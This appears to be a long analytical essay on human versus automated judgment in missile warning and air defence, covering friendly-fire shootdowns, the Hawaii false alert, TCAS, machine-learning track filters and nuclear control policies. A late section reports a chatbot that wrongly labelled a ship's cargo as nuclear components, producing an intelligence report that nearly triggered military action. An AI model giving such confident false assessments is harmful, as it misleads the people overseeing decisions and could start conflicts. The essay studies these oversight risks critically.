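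The role of automation is less clear, because neither Air Force Times nor TWZ reports whether software or a sailor first labelled the jets as missiles. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF trouble came partly from a software problem that affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. The captain made the final decision, but he and his team were using equipment that had failed without their knowledge.

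In both the Tornado and *Gettysburg* shootdowns, identification depended on a signal from the aircraft that did not get through, and nobody who could have acted on the fault knew about it. Both firing crews also had poor links to people with a better air picture. The *Gettysburg* had the large combat information centre that the Army had wanted to imitate, so more people and screens are not enough if they all rely on the same broken source. An "IFF not working" warning on the display would have been more useful to either crew than another person looking at a track with no reply.

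### The mistakes that nobody investigates

Governments investigate shootdowns, so the record covers cases in which people failed, whether or not the machine did too, but rarely those in which an operator decided that a supposed missile was an airliner and held fire. Hawley cites anecdotal reports of such near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, but they left no wreckage and so led to no inquiry. The *Gettysburg* investigators did find that the ship had targeted a third F/A-18 without firing at it. Knowing what prevented that shot would be as useful as knowing why the other two were not prevented.

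Because of this gap, the 2003 crews' two mistakes don't show how good a safeguard the crews were. Suppose that Patriot's software, left alone, would have fired at 100 friendly aircraft, and that crews stopped 98 of those shots. The crews would have been an excellent safeguard. If the software would have fired at only two and the crews stopped neither, they would have been no safeguard at all. Two aircraft would have been lost in either case, and the investigations and the 18% figure would have been the same.

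The opposite error, in which a crew overrules a correct warning and may let a missile through, is just as hard to count. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. That record is consistent with crews who would wrongly hold fire up to about 28% of the time, and also with crews who would fire at anything the system called a missile.

Secrecy and poor records limit the evidence further. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the board said there was often too little data to establish exactly why the friendly-fire incidents happened. The Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about the *Gettysburg*.

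Where recordings survive, engineers could fill part of the gap by replaying every track from a campaign through the software with no operators and counting how many friendly aircraft and real missiles it would have engaged. Comparing those totals with what the crews did would show how many mistakes the crews had prevented and how many they had added. This analysis would take far more work than investigating a crash, and most of the tracks would be of aircraft that landed safely.

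## Field evidence from warning crews, public alerts and other alarms

Ordinary operations are less well documented than shootdowns, but the record includes cases in which crews did their job. American missile warning crews had two unusually busy days in 2024. On 13 April Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel, and on 1 October it launched about 200 more missiles, almost all ballistic.

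### Iran's attacks on Israel

In April the alarm for a possible launch sounded about 300 times. Each time, the crew ran the same checks, including the two-person verification of the track. Air & Space Forces Magazine interviewed a sergeant whose crew had just begun working together. The crew members did not yet know one another's habits, so they said everything they were doing out loud. An officer at the Combined Space Operations Center, which passes warnings to bases and ships, remembered "sheer chaos" as staff made the calls.

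The warnings got through, but some were late. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* (2025), Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, a senior Space Force commander, recalled that a decade earlier the system was meant to handle "tens" of missiles at a time. He named latency and "mistyping", which seems to mean identifying a missile as the wrong type, as faults in April. Crews tracked each missile, identified it and sent the track only after confirming it. Because every track needed a person's approval, they were in the loop, although Schiess described them as "on the loop".

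A confirmation step that costs a few seconds for one missile can cost minutes in a salvo. Suppose a crew needs 20 seconds to confirm a track and a new one appears every 10 seconds. Each track then waits longer than the one before:

wait for track n = (n − 1) × (time to confirm − time between tracks)

The 30th track waits 290 seconds, nearly five minutes. If the crew could confirm each track in 12 seconds, the 30th would wait 58 seconds, and at 10 seconds there would be no queue. These numbers are invented, but they show why saving a few seconds per track matters so much in a large attack.

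Between April and October the Space Force looked for such improvements almost everywhere. Squadrons built training simulations from the April data, and a new work cycle gave crews set periods for practice. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron taught its techniques to the 11th. The operations center cut its reports to the critical information and removed some data-handling bottlenecks, so that both people and computers could record more events. Engineers delivered software that presented the data better. Commanders also learned when intelligence pointing to an attack justified reinforcing crews.

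The Space Force adopted "auto-release" for the Joint Tactical Ground Station, or JTAGS, which turns satellite data into warnings for forces in a region. JTAGS has detachments in Italy, Qatar, South Korea and Japan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Takes Over JTAGS Mission from the Army*. Auto-release sends tracks without waiting for a person to confirm them. Schiess said commanders allowed this only in a specific situation, because they did not want to risk a mistaken report of an attack on North America. His account implies, but does not state, that auto-release was in use by October.

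He did say that the October warnings were much faster. It is impossible to tell from the published accounts how much of the improvement came from automation. The Space Force introduced training, shorter reports and auto-release over the same six months, and all three reduce the same delay. The October attack also involved few weapons other than ballistic missiles, unlike the April attack, which the crews could learn from.

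Two accounts of the panel at which Schiess spoke credit different things. The magazine's account includes auto-release. *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy* (Davis, 2025), an article by a Space Force public affairs writer, mentions the better tactics that crews developed but not auto-release. It quotes Schiess's admission that the April performance "wasn't good enough" and his remark about latency, but omits that the system identified some missiles wrongly.

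The published figures are no more useful. *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) reports that the 11th squadron's work in 2024 increased "on-time warning" by 69%, a figure from the squadron's own award application. This could refer to the minutes of warning or to the share of warnings sent on time. If it refers to the share, at most about 59% were on time before, because a 69% increase from there reaches 100%. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a service profile of one officer, credits her with helping her team cut processing times by more than 38% in October and with a 74% "reduction" across 150 engagements, but doesn't explain what fell by 74%.

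The people the service chose for interview said little about mistakes. A lieutenant from the October crew could not point to anything that had gone poorly, and a commander declined to describe the weaknesses that training had exposed. The low casualty count does not show how well the crews performed either, because it depended on interceptors, pilots and where the missiles fell as well as on warnings. Much of their performance could be judged from a log showing when each missile was detected, confirmed and reported, whether its type was identified correctly, and whether auto-release was on. The Space Force may well have such a log but has not published one.

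### The false alert in Hawaii

The most thoroughly investigated failure of a public missile alert occurred on the morning of 13 January 2018, when the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state during a drill. Sensors played no part in the error.

The night supervisor had decided to test the day shift without notice during the changeover, when it would be hard to respond well. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the night shift, so he was not in place to supervise it. The night supervisor telephoned the watch centre, pretending to be U.S. Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the words "this is not a drill", which were not in the drill script.

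Wiley (2018) presented these preliminary findings to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. One officer reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and chose the live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts. The officer then clicked yes at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

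The software used the same screen, login and question for tests and live alerts. The agency had run the drill successfully 26 times, so its staff were used to clicking yes. It had changed its alert software only a month earlier, and many of the staff thought their training on it was inadequate, according to *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the report of a retired general whom the agency's director appointed to investigate.

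Better menus would have prevented a slip, in which someone means to send a test and selects the wrong line, but they would have done little to stop someone who believed missiles were coming and meant to send a live alert. Wiley could not tell which had happened because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, concluded that the officer believed the threat was real.

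A second person would have stopped the alert in either case. McGinnis (2018) testified for the FCC in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that only one officer was under the wrong impression, so requiring another to sign off would have prevented it. The other officers had heard the same recording without making that mistake. A second person is most useful in cases like this, and less useful when false satellite data convince both operators. The extra check would have taken seconds, and a North Korean missile needs about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii.

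Oliveira also found that colleagues had worried about this officer for more than ten years and that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The agency dismissed the officer, but it had known about the problem and had still let the officer alert the whole state alone.

The correction is more relevant to the question of authority. Wiley's timeline gives these steps:

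| Minutes after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer's own phone sounded, and the watch centre realised that the alert was live |
| 2 | The agency's director told the governor it was false |
| 5 | The agency cancelled the alert, which stopped repeats but did not inform anyone who had already received it |
| 13 | The agency posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat |
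| 17 | The governor shared the post, having been delayed because he did not know his Twitter password |
| 20 | Staff met to discuss sending a correction to phones and broadcasters |
| 23 | They telephoned the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which agreed to their plan after 45 seconds |
| 24 | An official began writing the correction |
| 38 | The agency sent it |

Staff understood the situation almost immediately, so lost awareness cannot explain the delay. They had the authority to issue a correction, but Oliveira found that they mistakenly thought they had to consult FEMA first. The consultation took only a few minutes. Far more time passed before the meeting, and writing and sending the message then took another 14 minutes. The checklist had no steps for correcting a false alert, although the agency's planners had already identified the need for an "all clear". A second state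 report, quoted in BuzzFeed's *A New Report on the Hawaii Missile Alert*, likewise found no protocol for deciding to send one.

Automation helped spread the mistake. Most broadcasters received the alert within seconds and retransmitted it, as did the phone companies. McGinnis testified that neither the broadcasters nor the phone companies had discretion to question it. But a real alert has to travel that fast, and a correction could have travelled just as fast if the agency had prepared one. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, neither the false alert nor the 38-minute delay would have occurred if Hawaii had adopted reasonable safeguards.

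The Hawaii alert is evidence that keeping a person in the loop is not enough. A person had to approve the message and wrongly did so. A little more automation would have helped, such as software that blocked a missile alert until two people had logged in. The agency introduced that requirement afterwards, along with a ready-made correction message.

### Frequent alarms in air traffic control and hospitals

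Neither Hawaii nor the Iranian attacks can show how often people respond to a real alarm after many false ones. Researchers have measured this in other jobs, which resemble missile warning in some ways and not others:

| | Air traffic conflict alerts | Hospital monitors | Airborne collision avoidance | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Routine | Many an hour | Rare for any one pilot | About ten missile events a day, but no nuclear attack so far |
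| Feedback | Within minutes | Usually soon, by checking the patient | Within a minute | Soon for ordinary launches, none for a nuclear attack |
| Can people undo a needless response? | Usually | Usually | Usually | Yes for sheltering, no for firing |
| Adversary | No | No | No | Yes |

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data on 495 such alerts, 45% of them false, for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore real ones or respond late. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or took longer to respond to them. The same group's 2009 conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*,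 which gives slightly different figures, also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close.

This is good evidence that professionals can cope with a high rate of false alarms. About 272 of the alerts were true, so a widespread habit of ignoring them would have shown up. But that sample is too small to rule out a controller ignoring one true alert in several hundred, and even that failure rate could matter in nuclear warning.

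Air traffic controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they were already watching and separating the traffic themselves, with the alert as a backup. A missile warning crew relies on the alarm to draw its attention to a launch, so it cannot start work early in the same way. When conflicts were hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to alert them, yet were less inclined to act when it did. A warning crew with one satellite view of an unfamiliar object faces much the same difficulty.

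Operators can also have good reason not to respond to an alert, so treating every unanswered alert as a sign of complacency would overstate the problem. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in centres controlling high-altitude air traffic were nuisance alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief.

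The sound of an alarm may also affect whether operators heed it. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines West African airspace, where an air traffic system recorded 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, or about one a day. It warns that controllers may disregard a system's alarms if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as its other alarms. Missile warning crews also get different kinds of alarm. Launch alarms are usually right, because crews see real missiles every day, but every nuclear attack alarm has been false. The 45% study therefore supports confidence in how crews handle ordinary launches, but provides little evidence about how they would treat an attack.

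The evidence from hospitals is less reassuring. Wickens and colleagues accepted that earlier research in health care had found that false alarms cause cry-wolf behaviour. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reported 187 audible alarms per bed per day in intensive care units, about one every eight minutes. Nurses checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 89% of them false.

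Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital to measure how they responded to patient-monitor alarms. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more needless alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the nurses could also have been busier at those times. They may also have been right to discount a monitor that kept going off for no reason.

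A missile warning crew on a quiet watch hears far fewer alarms than a nurse does. In April 2024 a crew heard hundreds during one attack, but those were mostly real, and each could mean a different missile. Alarm fatigue is more plausible if someone sets the sensors to report every doubtful heat source, or if an adversary stages harmless launches to wear the crew down, a risk nurses don't face.

### When pilots must follow the machine

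Aviation has one system that pilots must obey even if a human controller contradicts it, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until they are closest. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, TCAS warns crews above 20,000 feet when that time drops below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", in which the computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots are supposed to reach the advised rate of climb or descent within five seconds, without asking the controller.

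On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller handling them was working alone and moving between two screens. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert. It had also disabled the main telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

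The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed theirs. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from the left. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

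The crews could have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS advised, the two would have moved apart. Having both sources of advice was worse than having either alone, because each crew followed a different one.

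The crews were doing what their companies had taught them. The Boeing operator's manual instructed pilots to follow TCAS, while the Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, listed the Tupolev crew's descent and the controller's late intervention as immediate causes. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory regulations and the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night.

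Two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had already narrowly missed each other in January 2001, after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS. Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but the international rules did not address it. The German investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, concluded that following a TCAS advisory is the only procedure the system allows. Pilots must now follow the advisory even if the controller tells them otherwise.

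That rule makes sense even though TCAS is imperfect, because the controller may not know what TCAS has advised and a discussion would use up the time left to act. TCAS can reverse an advisory that is not working, but at Überlingen it advised the Tupolev to climb faster while the aircraft was still descending. TCAS depends on crews obeying it, so occasional disobedience can be more dangerous than having no system at all.

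The case for obeying TCAS also depends on conditions that nuclear warning lacks. The aircraft identify themselves, their crews want to avoid a collision, and a needless climb does little harm. A false alarm in regional warning also does little harm, since soldiers can leave the shelter afterwards, and they have little time to check the alarm first. Acting on the machine's warning at once may therefore be the best rule for them. An interception crew has less reason to follow this rule, because a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed cannot identify itself, as happened with the Tornado in 2003.

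Commanders can still copy the practice of deciding in advance which source takes priority, but the choice of source matters as much as having a rule. In June 1980, for example, NORAD's messages were wrong and the direct sensor data were right.

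## Machine learning in missile warning and the rules on human control

Traditional warning software applies rules that engineers have written, such as a minimum burn time for a missile. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples. Engineers give it many tracks that people have labelled as real or false, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The U.S. military wants such software for missile warning, and governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of those promises concern the decision to launch, but the software would affect the information that reaches the people who make that decision.

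### What is in service and what is planned

The best-documented project is False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a set of American warning satellites. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that the idea won $3 million in a competition for Space Force staff, and that the service expected to accept the software for operations by early 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also gives 2025 as the planned start. These planned dates do not establish that crews now use the software.

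Space Operations Command announced that on 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted into service a new data-processing part of FORGE, a ground system for the warning satellites. The command said this improves speed and accuracy, but processing can improve in these ways without machine learning.

Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* describes three tiers of AI in the Space Force: general office tools, tools for one profession, such as purchasing, and tools for one mission. It says mission tools "could include" an application that helps a missile warning crew instantly determine what type of missile it is tracking. In a summary for a trade audience, *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, Edwards (2026) changed "could include" to "include", which makes a possible tool sound like an existing one.

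The most ambitious plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In September 2026 it asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that proposals were due on 24 September and that companies would demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment. A successful demonstration would therefore not show how well the software handles classified data.

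Peck says the software's alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In an automated workflow, the alert would go straight to another machine. If one product supports all three, a commander could begin with analysts approving every alert and later remove that step without buying new software. Patriot crews made a similar choice in 1991 when they switched to automatic mode against Iraqi missiles.

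The DIU has published precise targets for speed and volume. The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute normally and bursts of about five gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much, which no crew could read. The DIU asks only for "significant" improvements in accuracy over existing systems. Five seconds is less than 3% of the three minutes that a warning team has on Blair's timeline, so a limit on errors would matter more to the team than saving another three seconds.

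| Project | Purpose | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| New FORGE data processing | Process warning satellite data | In service since September 2025, with no sign that it uses machine learning |
| False-track software | Identify tracks that are probably not missiles | Developed and tried on stored data, with operational use planned for 2025 |
| Missile-type application | Tell crews what they are tracking | An example of what the Space Force could build |
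| Synthesis engine | Combine sensor data with intelligence | Requested in September 2026 |

### Eighty per cent fewer false tracks

The false-track software examines dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false. Sodders reports that there are about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* gives the reduction as 70%. An 80% cut would leave 240 false alarms for each real event and a 70% cut would leave 360, so more than 99% of the remaining tracks would be false in either case.

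The strength of the claim that the software lost no real events depends on how many real events it examined, which Sodders does not report. If the study had the same mix of real and false tracks as normal operations, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones. Software that wrongly discarded 3.5% of real tracks would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 83. A perfect result on 10,000 real tracks would be much stronger evidence. The result would also be weaker evidence if the engineers tested the software on tracks they had used to train it, since a program can do very well on its training examples. Neither Sodders nor Northrop Grumman mentions a test by anyone outside the programme.

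The workload figures are also hard to interpret. Sodders writes that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. At 1,200 false alarms per real event, only five or six of those would be real, but the Missile Warning Center's more recent total averages about 320 missile events a month. The two sources probably count different things, so combining their figures would not give a reliable estimate of how many false alarms a crew sees.

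The accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software classifies as false. In Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024), Northrop manager John Stengel says the system will indicate when something does not look like a real missile and leave the decision to the operator. But Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see.

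If the software mistakes a real missile for a false track but only labels it, an operator can disagree with the label. If it removes the track, the operator never sees it, and having a person review the remaining tracks does not help. The software could instead move doubtful tracks to a second list, but operators would have to check that list often enough to find a rare mistake, and people did badly at this kind of monitoring in experiments.

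Anita McCorvey, who led the winning team, wants operators to have less to read and evaluate, so that "all they have to do is make the final decision". This would help a crew that has too many tracks to examine. But operators also learn what a false track looks like by reading and evaluating tracks, and Bainbridge argued that people who give up such work become worse at the final decision.

### How learned software can fail

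A program with written rules fails when its engineers have not provided for a case, such as a research rocket launched from a ship. They can read the rules, notice the omission and add a line. A learned program fails when its training examples included nothing similar, and it may store what it has learned as millions of numbers, none of which stands for "ship". To correct it, engineers have to collect new examples, train it again and retest it on the old cases, because retraining may make it fail on cases it used to get right.

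The shortage of examples is more serious for some tasks than for others. The satellites have recorded many real launches, so software can learn what a missile looks like. But they have never recorded a nuclear attack, so software meant to recognise one would have to learn from simulations, and it might recognise only attacks that resemble what the simulations' writers imagined.

New and modified weapons create a similar problem. Stengel says engineers have to add them to the training scenarios. Until they do, the software may misjudge them. Space Systems Command notes that hypersonic weapons look dimmer than other missiles, and that some can glide and manoeuvre, which makes them particularly difficult to track.

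A simplified example shows how the software could be very confident about such a weapon and still be wrong. Suppose it judges tracks only by their brightness, b. Typical false tracks have a brightness of 1 and typical missiles a brightness of 3. From these examples, the software learns this rule:

P(missile) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4(b − 2)))

The rule gives a typical missile a 98% chance of being a missile and a typical false track a 2% chance. If an enemy launches a new missile with a brightness of only 0.5, the rule gives it a chance of about 0.25%. The software is therefore more confident in dismissing this real missile than in dismissing a typical false track, even though its training data included nothing so dim. Its confidence depends on how far the object is from the dividing line at 2, not on how many similar objects were in the training data. Real software uses more features and more complicated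 formulas, but it can make the same mistake.

An enemy could exploit this by making a missile resemble the tracks that the software discards, or by creating heat sources that resemble missiles. If engineers retrain the software on operational records, the enemy could also stage launches to influence what it learns. New kinds of measurement may be a better defence than new analysis, because a decoy that gives off the right amount of heat may still have the wrong shape or motion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that the DIU asked in February for sensors that can distinguish decoys from real missiles and hopes to demonstrate some in orbit within two years.

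The September request asks for confidence scores on alerts. As in the earlier calibration example, such scores can greatly overstate the danger if threats were far more common in the test data than they are in service. ExecutiveGov reports that the DIU also wants "high-confidence notifications" about objects that are close together, even when the data are degraded. Worse data should normally lower confidence. Software could meet both demands honestly by issuing no alert or returning "unknown" in doubtful cases, but a company that wanted to impress the buyer might prefer software that reported high confidence even then.

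### Where it could do better than people or rules

The strongest argument for the false-track software is that satellites are improving, and Stengel points out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. A good filter would let crews use better satellites without examining every extra track, and would give them more time for each doubtful one.

Another reasonable use of machine learning is telling closely spaced objects apart, which the DIU says existing tools struggle to do. In a salvo, two missiles flying close together could appear as one track. A program that compares many small differences in motion and brightness might separate them where a person or a simple rule could not. The DIU's request is evidence that the military needs this ability, but not that any company can supply it.

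In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The computers that Hart and Goldwater described in 1980 already did something like this, so machine learning would improve an existing check. Agahi also suggests looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a fault, and notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

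Machine learning that detects abnormal sensor readings would be useful, but it would not have stopped the best-documented false alarms. The sensors were working correctly in the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, and the Soviet satellites of 1983 detected real sunlight, so their readings might have looked normal. A simple rule comparing NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data would have exposed the American errors without machine learning.

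Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, argues that AI can help decision-makers by saving time, reducing mental effort or making data more certain, and that improving any one of these improves the decision. This is too optimistic. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result, an operator who relies on it can decide sooner and with less effort and still make a worse decision.

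### Rules on launching and rules on warning

The 2022 U.S. Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States made much the same promise that year in a paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Read literally, the word "informing" extends the promise beyond launch to missile warning, because a warning informs the President. But the promise does not define which actions are critical. Reporting an attack to the President surely is. Discarding one faint track among thousands may seem too minor to count, but it would be critical if the track turned out to be a missile. The posture review is also only policy, and a later administration can replace it.

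In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons, and checks that communications from command authorities are genuine. Both safeguards concern orders sent down the chain of command rather than warnings sent up it.

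In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes this as a joint statement that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This commitment is narrower than the one in the posture review. A government could honour it even if software detected a supposed attack, assigned the detection a confidence level and wrote the warning, as long as a person ordered any retaliation.

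The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution in late 2025 on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Officials normally count early warning as part of that system, so the resolution covers more than the launch decision.

Another American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons in general. An essay by the business ethicist Michael Santoro for the Modern War Institute at West Point explains that the directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not specify when someone must exercise that judgment, or require a person to approve every use of force. Software that only reports launches is not a weapon, so the directive would normally affect it only if it were part of one.

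| Text | The decision to use force | The warning before it |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing the President, which it leaves undefined |
| Defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | Positive human action to carry out the President's decision | A general statement about nuclear safeguards, but no specific rule |
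| U.S.-China statement, 2024 | Human control | No rule |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | A call for human control | Within its subject, but not binding |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment | No rule, unless the software is part of a weapon |

None of these texts specifies how accurate warning software must be, how much time a crew must have to question it, or whether the software may discard a track that nobody has seen. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that rules on human control are insufficient for this reason. She thinks it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that leaders must rely on it to keep up.

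### A false report about a Chinese ship

A recent case shows how AI can mislead people who keep full control of the final decision. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the U.S. military prepared to act on it.

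The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report, which went out to the military. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake.

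The main facts come from unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one made the widely quoted claim that the report "almost started a war". Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* notes that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* reports that U.S. Central Command also did not immediately respond.

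Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, but admits that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error. Without knowing what the manifest said, outsiders cannot tell whether the analyst ignored evidence that contradicted the chatbot or had none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

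Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the mistake happened under direct human supervision. The commanders had complete authority to call off the operation but no reason to while they believed the report. Its standard format may have made it more convincing, since it would have looked as if an analyst had written it from checked sources. People also corrected the mistake, so the case gives some support to keeping them in the chain. They had time to correct it because a ship moves slowly. A crew with three minutes to assess a missile would have much less time to trace a claim back to a chatbot.

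This case is relevant to missile warning because intelligence can influence how officers judge a warning. By Blair's account, NORAD could count strategic intelligence as one of the two sources it needed for high confidence, so a false report of preparations for an attack could take the place of a second sensor. The case did not itself involve missile warning, however, and a chatbot that interprets documents differs greatly from software that classifies infrared tracks.

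The DIU's planned engine would combine sensor data and intelligence reports in one product. If a chatbot had written one of those reports, or had based it on the same sensor data, the engine could count a single mistake as two pieces of evidence. Operators who saw only the combined confidence score could not detect this. They would need to see which sources contributed to the score and whether those sources were independent.

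### Approving each decision or monitoring the system

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the U.S. National Defense University, want militaries to enforce human involvement. In *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), they define meaningful involvement as the sustained ability to understand, challenge or override the system, either when a decision is made or earlier through the system's design. They think the risk comes from weak human engagement, and that more automation does not increase it by itself. They propose checkpoints where the system must wait for a person once a situation reaches a set level of seriousness. They also call for outputs people can understand and logs investigators can audit.

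A checkpoint ensures that someone approves a step, but the Hawaii officer passed one by clicking yes. Annett and Giordano recognize that passive oversight is inadequate, so they also ask for training and a critical review of the software's assumptions. They do not test whether crews could do all this in the time available. They accept that urgent operations may need more automation, so their proposal does not resolve the hardest case, a decision that is both urgent and extremely serious.

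Logs are the most practical part of the proposal. With a log for the Chinese ship, commanders could have seen which statements came from a chatbot and whether anyone had checked them. In missile warning, a record of each track, the software's answer and the operator's answer would show how often operators corrected the software's answer and how often they made it worse.

Santoro opposes relying on people to approve each decision. He argues that every system must balance missed threats against false alarms, and that senior people should set this balance in advance instead of leaving it to a frightened operator. If operators use reliable clues from context, he says, engineers can add those clues to the software. If a situation is too unusual for software trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect a person under pressure to do better. He wants operators to watch for signs that the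 whole system is going wrong, such as strange outputs or gradual changes in its behaviour, and intervene when they see them.

His point about setting the balance in advance fits missile warning well, because a crew should not have to decide in three minutes how many false alarms are worth one missed attack. His argument about unusual situations is weaker because it applies to an operator who has no more information than the system, whereas warning crews can telephone another site, check a launch notice or compare displays, as duty officers did in June 1980.

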